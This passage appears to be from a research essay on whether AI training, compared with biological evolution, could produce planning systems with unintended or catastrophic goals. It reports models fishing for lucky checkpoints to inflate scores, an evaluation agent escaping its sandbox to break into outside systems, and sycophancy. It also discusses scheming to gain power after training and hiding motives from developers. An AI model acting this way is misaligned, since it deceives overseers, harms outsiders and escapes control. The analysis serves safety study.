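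*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani et al., 2025) describes evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents in which foraging by sight and predation appeared. In worlds where food lay far from water, agents with a compass-like sense evolved to make long journeys from the sea to the land and back. Agents with good enough sensors also evolved to attack one another, with the winner taking everything on the contested square.

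The long journeys evolved reliably in large worlds. In small worlds, a useful behaviour might appear in one run but not another, or vanish after an early accident or the spread of a mutation that did harm in the long run. This is a small example of how the role of luck can depend on population size, which is hard to see from a single history such as the Earth's.

These behaviours have complex effects, but none requires foresight. An agent could make the long journey without representing it beforehand, by following two rules: go inland when short of food, and go back towards the sea when short of water. Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, hopes that larger worlds will eventually produce something like an octopus or a bird, but says that nobody knows what that would take.

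In another experiment, selection shaped what agents found rewarding, and the agents learned during their lifetimes how to behave. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) reports that two lineages of prey with different evolved rewards came to coexist in one simulated world. One relied mainly on staying in groups and the other mainly on individual escape. This resembles Chiappe and MacDonald's proposal that selection fixes human motives and leaves the means open. But the motives in the simulation concerned only predators and other prey, which the agents met all the time.

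In the artificial worlds, mutation and survival produced, without any reward, routines that look purposeful, but the evidence for planners comes from systems trained by gradient descent.

### Long tasks that a user describes

A Sokoban agent can pursue only the goal built into its game, whereas a user can give a language model almost any goal that words can describe. This is the flexibility that Cosmides and Tooby expect of a planner, except that the goal comes from the user. Researchers can measure how well current models achieve such goals without knowing exactly what happens inside the network.

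METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software. A week-long task normally consists of many steps that depend on one another, so a model has to keep the goal fixed while it chooses, tests and corrects the means.

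The rapid improvement looks secure, but any particular horizon is only a rough guide. Faisal notes that people have not completed most of the longest tasks under test conditions, so the human times in the new set are largely estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

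Models perform worse on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the difference may come from using extrapolations instead of direct measurements. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) also tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

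### An unproved theorem and an undiscovered method

In mathematics, AI has reached targets that no person had reached. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October, OpenAI released manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in 11.

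No reward in training can have favoured settling Erdős's conjecture, because nobody had settled it. But models are rewarded for solving other mathematical problems, and many steps in a new proof are of familiar kinds. In Koenigshofer's terms, the relations recur with new details. A failed proof does no harm, so a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail. The physicists who asked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere could not test their answer by trial and error.

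Epoch AI tested a different kind of discovery by asking two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new technique for training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

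Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seemed to come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Further tests suggest that the novelty of the target was not the only problem. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, and they still did not match its result. Fable 5 also failed to match it when the experimenters gave it the text. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out a known idea. Differences in feedback may be another part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and training can reward correct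 ones. A training experiment, by contrast, takes hours, and its result varies by chance.

Models show a similar gap on work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best recent result on the design task was "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness may not last.

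### Where the goal comes from

The mathematical results show that a trained system can pursue a specific, unprecedented outcome that someone describes to it. They don't show what the system values. A model may work on a conjecture only because training rewarded it for completing tasks, in which case the conjecture is a new way to achieve a goal it already had. If the user asked for a different theorem, the model would work on that one.

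In the Epoch AI experiment, both models reran almost identical training runs without being asked and benefited from the luckiest results, although their notes show they knew this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, exploiting the way people measure success without doing what they want. They leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

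If the models were aiming at a higher score, they were no longer pursuing the user's goal. But a high score is not a one-off goal, because training rewards it repeatedly. To show that it had a one-off goal of its own, a system would have to keep working towards one particular outcome that no user had requested and no reward had resembled, and give up easier rewards to reach it. The Sokoban agent had no opportunity to do this, and people gave the mathematical model its targets.

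## Where does the comparison between evolution and AI training break down?

Nobody has yet shown that a trained system has a one-off goal of its own, so people who expect such systems still rely heavily on the example of humans. How much they can learn from it depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution. Both processes build complicated things through repeated feedback without representing any future outcome. But they differ in what they adjust, what they keep, what they start from and how much people supervise them.

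### Capacity and goals

People use evolution to support two claims. The first, about capacity, is that a blind process can produce an inner agent with foresight. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist keeps bringing up human evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimization loop producing a general intelligence. The second, about goals, is that rewarding a behaviour does not determine what the resulting agent will want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

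Strange goals and foresight can occur separately, so neither is evidence of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book. A squirrel hides nuts because it wants to, probably without knowing that this will give it food in winter. Selection favoured survival and reproduction, but it gave the squirrel an urge to hoard, which requires no foresight. A chess program, by contrast, can search many moves ahead for a goal that its programmers specified exactly.

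Only the claim about capacity depends on how blind selection produced planners. The claim about goals matters for what a planner would do once it existed.

### A recipe for a brain or the brain itself

Natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing which genes are common. The genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns for a lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections.

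Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered this difference important enough to reject the analogy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he divides the analogy into three parts. First, an outer algorithm searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design, so programmers can have no idea how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expected AGI to have at most two of these features.

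Byrnes prefers to compare evolution with the engineers who write the program code, the genome with that code, a person's lifetime of learning with a training run, and an adult with a trained system. He points out that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but did not run an automated search over thousands of generations of aircraft. He also argues that automated search is best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so they are better suited to human design.

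People still design the learning algorithms, as Byrnes predicted, but the Sokoban network learned a search procedure that nobody wrote. Gradient descent can therefore produce some of what he expected engineers to design.

Byrnes's comparison also makes the human case more relevant in one respect. He compares training with what people learn during their lives, and Viktor Zhdanov's aim of eradicating smallpox came from such learning. However, selection had already prepared Zhdanov's brain for learning, and perhaps for planning. His example shows that learning by repeated feedback can lead to a one-off goal if the learner starts with a suitable design. It leaves open whether engineers supply such designs.

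#### The genome as a bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same difference in another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about three billion bases. Each base is one of four kinds, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much. Storage capacity is only a rough guide to how much a system has learned, but the rate of learning differs too. Selection can add only a few bits to the genome each generation, whereas gradient descent computes a slope for every weight from each batch of training text.

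A tight limit on size makes a planner more likely because it favours compact methods that work in many situations, such as a program that can solve any maze, while a looser limit reduces that pressure by giving the network room to memorise many separate responses. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Llama was mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns. It has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before it produces the next fragment of text. To reason for longer, it must write down intermediate results and read them back.

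They call this a wild guess about the models of 2024, and thought the models of August 2025 already seemed less shallow. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, which gets around the limit. A store of shallow patterns also seems a poor explanation for how models finish week-long software tasks.

The other effect is that gradient descent can find and refine complicated mechanisms, including mechanisms for planning, much faster than mutation can. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the network's size and the variety of its tasks. So this difference alone gives no clear reason to expect gradient descent to produce planners more or less often than evolution would.

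#### What the bottleneck does to goals

Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome helps explain why some people are truly honest. Our ancestors had to seem like good friends long before they were clever enough to judge when lying was safe. Genes could not encode a complete guide to deception, and making people really care about their friends was a simpler way to get much the same behaviour. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could find other ways to produce friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even an AI trained in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers would not end up with human values. Most animals did not end up with them either. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

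But the bottleneck also made it harder for selection to give precise goals to the agents it produced. A person forms a concept such as "number of descendants" only after years of learning, and for most of history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Selection could more easily attach rewards to signals that the senses already supplied, such as sweetness. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the same weights that store a model's concepts, so it could in principle link a concept directly to the model's behaviour. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, another essay by Pope, adds that AI systems encounter human values during training and so learn to understand them.

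An agent can understand a value without acting on it, as swindlers do. Direct control of the weights therefore allows more exact goals than a genome could specify, but also a wider range of unintended ones.

### What disappears at death

Quintin Pope's main objection to the analogy concerns waste. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to go through a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while its trained good behaviour fails to keep up. They cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope replies that this rise had a cause that AI training lacks.

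His argument begins with an estimate. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

per generation, which Pope gives as about 1.2 billion. Selection takes a single step in that time. In most animals, death then erases nearly everything the brain has learned. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If only one part in 10,000 survives in this way, then 1.2 billion divided by 10,000 still leaves 120,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

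The figure is rough because it equates one brain update with one step of selection. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more. But most people spend much of their lives learning things that others already know, which adds nothing to culture. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be much faster.

In Pope's account, people pulled ahead because learning began to accumulate across generations, not because individual brains suddenly improved. AI developers lose far less learning than evolution did, because a training run keeps what it has learned from one step to the next. To repeat the human pattern, Pope argues, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective did not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In an experiment he cites, the inner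 learner used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learner's computation.

New models often start from scratch, so earlier models' learning is lost, as it might be through death. Pope notes that each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of the newest model's computation. Reusing their learning perfectly would therefore be a modest gain compared with the sudden release that Pope describes in human history.

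#### Was culture only a matter of passing things on?

This history may be too simple. Many young animals learn by copying their parents, and a young beaver may grow up behind a dam that its parents built. So animals were passing on some benefits of a lifetime to the next generation long before humans existed. If passing on more was so useful, it is odd that selection took so long to produce animals that did it. Perhaps our ancestors already passed on about as much as was worthwhile, until something else made it worth passing on more. That change may have been the start of culture as a search process of its own, in which practices vary, spread and build on one another across many brains at once. If so, one blind process accidentally started a second, much faster one. We know too little about how that happened to be sure that nothing similar could happen in AI.

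In Boyd and colleagues' imitation model, easy copying alone did not help the population, which gives another reason for doubt. Byrnes makes a similar criticism of Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says that progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope explains the transmission at length but leaves out the selecting and the building. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell without any outside test which ideas make sense.

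Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could not yet select good ideas and build on them over time. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, but a model's weights usually stay the same after it identifies a mistake in a conversation. Later progress was concentrated in fields with checkable answers, which partly fits his account.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the conditions Pope sets for a repeat of the human pattern, arguing that the inner learner would only have to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, while the outer process failed to control it. The inner learner would not need billions of times more power, and it would not matter whether anybody created it deliberately. Reproductive success still constrains culture, for example by limiting the size of celibate religious movements,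 but it has not stopped cultures from spreading practices that reduce reproduction.

Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz replies that both closely resemble people working out how to teach one another. Pope expects the jump to be smaller than the human one and easier to study as it happens.

#### Speed, planning and stable goals

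This dispute is mostly about how fast abilities grow once a capable learner exists, and much less about whether a planner appears at all. If rats compare routes before choosing one, as the recordings suggest, simple planning arose in animals that pass on very little of what they learn. So the loss of learning at death may have slowed evolution without preventing it from producing foresight, and avoiding that loss should mainly make training faster. The more ambitious human goals required culture, but AI systems receive a large part of human culture as training text.

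How a system retains what it learns could affect its goals more. People acquire goals throughout life, often by copying others, and each generation acquires a somewhat different set. A model with fixed weights starts every conversation with the same dispositions, so tests of its behaviour are more informative. This advantage would shrink if models kept learning after release. Byrnes warns that a system that keeps discovering things creates new options for itself, as people did when they invented birth control and video games. Its developers could not have tested how it would respond to options that did not yet exist.

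### Learning from planners

Evolution produced planners without an existing one to copy, whereas pretraining uses text written by people, who already plan. Recipes, military histories and engineers' reports record people choosing actions for their expected results, often with their reasons and the alternatives they rejected.

This should greatly reduce the problem of reachability, because even part of a planning mechanism can help with prediction. If a network gets slightly better at predicting the next step of somebody else's plan, its error falls slightly, so gradient descent can favour the improvement even if the network cannot yet complete a plan of its own. Mowshowitz suggests that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, already contained simulated optimizers, because it had to predict people who pursue goals.

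Training text also describes kinds of goals that natural selection could never supply. A model can learn how people represent an unprecedented outcome from text about the campaign to eradicate smallpox, or about a fictional campaign in a novel.

A system can copy the results of planning without planning. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, a podcast from early 2026, Byrnes says that language models get their power mainly from imitation. They are trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and they respond to a situation much as people in similar situations did. He thinks human brains get their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a world model. He therefore expects language models to do worse the further they get from anything people have written about.

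Shapira answered that models could already do so much that the limit seemed less important than it once had. A few months later, an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which no text could have shown it how to do. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the result does not show how far imitation alone can go. But for the question of capacity, it matters less which method produced the ability than that the two are combined. Pretraining supplies many of the parts of planning, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whichever parts help to complete long tasks. This combination gives at least as good a reason to expect inner agents with foresight as any other difference from evolution.

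#### Would a copy of human text want human things?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting people doesn't make a system resemble them. A model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and what friendly people will say without becoming friendly. They compare the model to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between extremely alien creatures, given trillions of examples and an enormous amount of time.

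*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical 2025 review of their book, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training. Human text encodes human values and ways of thinking, and Collier finds nothing very alien in the failures of AI systems so far. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps users engaged, which is profitable. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist. Collier remarks that people can understand jealousy, and that developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

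Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss flattery, but they compare it to the squirrel's urge to hoard. Training often rewarded models for pleasing users, and the data did not clearly separate "help the person" from "make the person say you helped". The two sides largely agree about this cause but disagree about whether it is at all reassuring.

The example is somewhat reassuring, because people recognise flattery as a motive and can test for it. Human examples narrow the range of likely goals, at least before reinforcement learning changes them. That range still includes ambition, revenge and deceit, which are also recognisable but can be harmful.

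### Breeders and blind steps

Nobody supervised natural selection, whereas AI developers choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards, examine the result, and decide whether to release, change or discard it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, consider this supervision the most important difference between AI development and ordinary Darwinian evolution. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems would favour selfish ones.

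Hendrycks relies on Richard Lewontin's minimal definition of natural selection, which requires only variation, inheritance and differences in success. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet these conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeders have chosen meek and obedient dogs and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, which produced the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce its successor by making varied copies of itself in the wild.

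AI training is more like breeding than wild evolution, but developers have more control than breeders do. A breeder must wait for a suitable puppy to be born, while gradient descent calculates a useful change to every weight. Developers can also copy one another's discoveries and replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich emphasise these large leaps, which natural selection rarely makes.

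This control makes planners more likely, because developers want them. According to Collier, every major AI laboratory explicitly aims to build systems that can form goals and carry out long-term plans. Natural selection had no such aim. Developers could use the same control to avoid building planners, but the demand for systems that complete long tasks discourages this.

#### Guided selection and unseen motives

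Developers' control over training should also make an AI's goals more predictable, but only where developers know what to look for. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* observes that evolution could not select against a liking for ice cream in our ancestors, because ice cream did not exist. Developers, by contrast, can train against unwanted behaviour once they see it. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and rarely collected it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same rewards, so the training could not distinguish them. Varying the coin's position during training would help to separate the two goals, but developers would first have to notice the difference.

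Breeders have the same difficulty. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers, unlike breeders, can examine a network's internal activity, as the Sokoban researchers did. But methods for reading plans are easier to check than methods for reading motives, because an experimenter can compare a plan with the moves that follow, while two different motives may lead to the same behaviour for a long time.

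An agent might also hide its motives on purpose. Boudry and Friederich discuss an AI that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be obedient. They reply that this pretence presupposes the selfishness Hendrycks was trying to explain, and that if the selfishness did not build up gradually over many generations of AI systems, natural selection did not cause it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it does little to show that training is safe. Gradient descent might produce an unwanted goal without any selection for selfishness, as in CoinRun, and the agent could then have a reason to hide that goal. Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that they do not rule out such scenarios, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army, for example, could breed a very dangerous AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

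They also limit their claim to systems that people keep under control. An AI that copied itself without supervision would resemble a domestic animal that had gone feral, and blind selection could take over. Even then, they think an intelligent system might direct its own development by criteria it had chosen.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises a story by Byrnes in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. Unlike evolution, Ev has intentions, but he is not there to correct anything as people learn and invent. The story suggests that AI training resembles evolution only weakly while developers check a system often, but more strongly as the system spends longer learning and acting alone.

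### What human desires are evidence of

Yudkowsky and Soares know that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but they still defend the claim about goals. They argue that both processes keep whatever produces the right behaviour, and that the easiest mechanism to find is often a substitute for the intended goal. People evolved a taste for sugar because sweetness used to indicate nourishment. They now make sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and use contraception, which separates sex from reproduction. On this view, developers act like natural selection rather than like engineers, because they reward behaviour without knowing what mechanism produces it.

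Pope objects that each person learns from birth, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, not one system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. We should expect them to behave differently, and the difference tells us little about how one trained AI will behave in a new situation. Mowshowitz accepts this description but finds it worrying. He argues that if an agent's goals depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing those details should expect surprises.

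The comparison is also weak because natural selection never had a constant target, whereas developers can reward the same behaviour throughout training. Selection favoured dark moths in sooty woods, then pale moths once the air cleared. Human desires have also drifted less from what selection favoured than the usual examples imply. Many people still want children and take great trouble to protect them, and selection favoured those desires directly. People mostly lack the abstract aim of maximising copies of their genes, but no genome could easily have given them that aim.

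Collier adds that the conclusion does not seem to depend on the evidence offered for it. The book argues that AI will have alien values because people grow AI systems instead of designing them. Yet Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand. His reason then was that rapid self-improvement would distort an AI's values. This does not refute the argument, since an argument can gain new support over time, but it suggests that the comparison with evolution is not what convinced him.

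Mowshowitz defends the comparison by arguing that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely be more optimistic about AI. So the history we do observe must make us at least somewhat less optimistic.

This is correct, but the amount can be very small. Suppose someone starts at 50% on the hypothesis that training processes in general tend to produce agents with unintended goals. If the hypothesis is true, humans had a 99% chance of ending up with goals other than genetic fitness. If it is false, they still had a 90% chance, because of the special limits of a genome. Observing actual humans then raises the probability only to

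0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

Observing humans who cared only about genetic fitness would have lowered the probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show how Mowshowitz can be right that human history is evidence while Pope is nearly right that we can ignore it. CoinRun and the flattering chatbots are more useful evidence about goals because they come from AI training itself.

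These objections do less to weaken the claim that a selection process can produce foresightful agents able to pursue one-off goals, since that claim needs humans only as proof that this is possible. Because of the observation selection effect, our existence tells us little about how likely that outcome is. An estimate of how likely AI training is to produce such agents therefore has to rest mostly on how training differs from evolution.

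| Difference from evolution | Chance of an inner agent with foresight | Predictability of its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Training sets the weights directly, without a small genome in between | Unclear: less pressure towards compact general methods, but much faster refinement | Disputed: more exact goals become possible, and so do more unintended ones |
| Training keeps what it learns instead of losing most of it at death | Little change, though abilities may develop faster | Higher while the weights stay fixed, lower if the system keeps learning after release |
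| Pretraining copies text by beings who already plan | Higher | Probably higher at first, but later reinforcement can change the goals |
| Engineers choose the data and rewards and inspect the results | Higher, because they want systems that plan | Higher for behaviour they can test, with little change for motives they cannot see |

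## Could training produce a system that aims at a catastrophe which can happen only once?

If an AI system destroyed humanity during training, nobody would be left to score the result and adjust its weights. Training therefore can't teach a system to cause that outcome in the way it teaches a Sokoban agent to push boxes onto targets. But selection never favoured anybody for eradicating smallpox either. A trained system could come to aim at a catastrophe by a similarly indirect route:

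1. Developers train the system on many kinds of task, and training strengthens whatever helps it succeed across them.
2. One thing that helps is an ability to plan towards whatever goal the system currently represents.
3. A catastrophe becomes such a goal, or a means to one.
4. The system is able to bring it about.

None of these steps requires training to have rewarded a catastrophe. Training rewards ordinary successes, such as programs that pass their tests. Planning gets stronger because it contributes to those successes, and it then works for other goals too, just as the reasoning a hunter uses to trap a monkey also works for purposes unrelated to food. A model that has learned from human text can represent nuclear war or the extinction of a species without having experienced either. Causing a catastrophe would largely involve familiar activities, such as writing software and persuading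 people, and training could have rewarded each of these in harmless settings.

The argument is coherent, but every part of it has to be true of the same system. Current models' record on long tasks and open mathematical problems is good evidence that they can plan. There is much less evidence about how a catastrophe would become a system's goal.

### Traits that spread without reward

Under natural selection, a trait can spread without helping its carriers if it usually accompanies another trait that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning, and that the same equation describes it. For each response a model might give, let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the response's probability, and let *s* be the amount of some trait in the response. The average level of the trait, *T*,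 then changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

The covariance on the right is positive when the responses that gain probability tend to be the ones with more of the trait. Biologists know this as the Price equation. (The full version has a second term, which is zero for any trait that an observer can read off the response itself.)

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a hint. It follows the hint in 30% of its responses, and half of those are right, compared with a quarter of its other responses. One training step multiplies the probability of every right response by 1.1 and that of every wrong one by about 0.95. Hint-following then rises to about 30.8%, although the reward depended only on being right.

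Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a language model with half a billion parameters. Over 100 training steps, they rewarded only correct answers to arithmetic questions. The questions came with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the models on a fixed set of 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Copying hints had earned these models rewards in training, even though copying a wrong one never had. Copying may be easier than arithmetic for a model this small, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about larger models.

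The equation also contains a version of the recurrence requirement. If no response shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the dependence explicit. A behaviour that appears in a fraction π of attempts gains

κη × π × *Ā*

in log-weight with each batch of training, where *Ā* is how much better than the alternatives those attempts score on average, and κη is a constant of the training method. The report compares predictions with outcomes across 318 training runs. It finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning predicts its later frequency better in combination with its advantage under the reward.

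A plan to cause a real catastrophe appears in none of the training attempts (π = 0), so training neither encourages nor discourages it. But a disposition such as "do whatever raises the score" may appear in a large share of attempts, and nothing confines it to the situations where it developed.

### Harm on request and harm as a means

The simplest way for a model to get a catastrophic goal is for a user to give it one. A model that can work towards proving a theorem because a user asked could work towards a destructive outcome for the same reason, without any lasting aims of its own. Developers treat such misuse as a separate problem from misalignment, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* on its models, for example, covers chemical and biological weapons separately from misalignment.

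Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, because such requests recur even if the catastrophe could happen only once. A determined person can get around this by dividing the project into harmless-looking requests. In that case, only the person aims at the catastrophe, while the model pursues a series of ordinary goals.

A system can also cause harm as a means to something else. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation left its supposedly isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI had loosened its usual restrictions to see what the models could do, and stresses that the models had not developed a political agenda. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu,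 Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an example of reward hacking with real-world consequences. On that reading, the break-in was a means to a higher score on the evaluation.

The incident shows that an agent will harm outsiders on the way to a goal, but break-ins are familiar and people can recover from them. A catastrophe would be useful only to an agent whose goal was so large or long-lasting that human control stood in its way. An agent trying to pass a test that lasts an afternoon has little to gain from overthrowing a government. It might still cause a disaster without aiming at one, as the Pleistocene hunters probably did. The danger of this route therefore depends on how far into the future a system's goals extend.

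### Goals that outlast the episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contains the most detailed analysis of that question. It defines an *episode* as the stretch of time over which training actively pushes a model to improve its results. If a model works on a program for an hour, gets a score at the end, and nothing that happens later affects its training, the episode is that hour. Developers may use the word for some other unit, so finding an episode's true length requires looking at how the feedback reaches the weights. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after the episode ends.

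Such goals matter because they could lead a model to *scheme*, which Carlsmith uses to mean performing well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must also have a beyond-episode goal and judge that scoring well now will serve that goal.

Carlsmith describes two ways training might produce a beyond-episode goal. The goal might arise as a by-product, before or after the model understands its situation, and survive because it is compatible enough with scoring well. Or gradient descent might create the goal in a model that already understands its situation, because wanting future power makes the model try harder to score well.

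He gives several reasons to take this seriously. Goals may have no time limit unless something adds one, so a model that learned to aim for working software might aim to have it next year as well as today. A schemer would score well with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, whereas the honest goals that produce high scores are much more specific. Developers also have commercial reasons to train systems for long projects, such as making money for a company over the next year.

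But training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for something later. Developers can look for situations that expose this, preferably before the model understands that it is in training. Gradient descent would also have to turn an honest model into a schemer through small changes that each improve the score, which is the reachability problem again. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to the idea that training builds such goals because they are useful, but he cannot rule it out. Scheming may also fail to protect the model's goal, since training keeps altering the model and could alter the goal too. And a schemer has to spend effort working out why it should behave well and watching for chances to stop, which could lower its scores.

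Carlsmith's overall estimate, which he describes as a gut number, was about 25%. It applies to a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks.

The episode plays much the same part in his argument as the generation did in the calculation about rare events. Training selects against a beyond-episode goal if it reduces reward within the episode, whatever the goal would achieve later. Training might therefore remove such a goal, as selection removes a gene for an event that never comes, unless the goal also earns reward within the episode. A gene cannot benefit from an event that has not happened, but a model with foresight can act today on what it expects tomorrow. If it behaves well now because it expects power later, the distant goal earns reward in the present.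 This explains how training might fail to remove such a goal, but it is a weaker reason to think that training would create one, since a model that simply cared about its tasks would earn the same reward with less reasoning.

Training can instil goals that nobody intended. The standard example is the CoinRun agent of 2022, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, although reaching the end was a goal it had met in every training level. Researchers still lacked a principled account of how an agent's training history determines what it will pursue in a new environment, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

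### Models that aim at the grader

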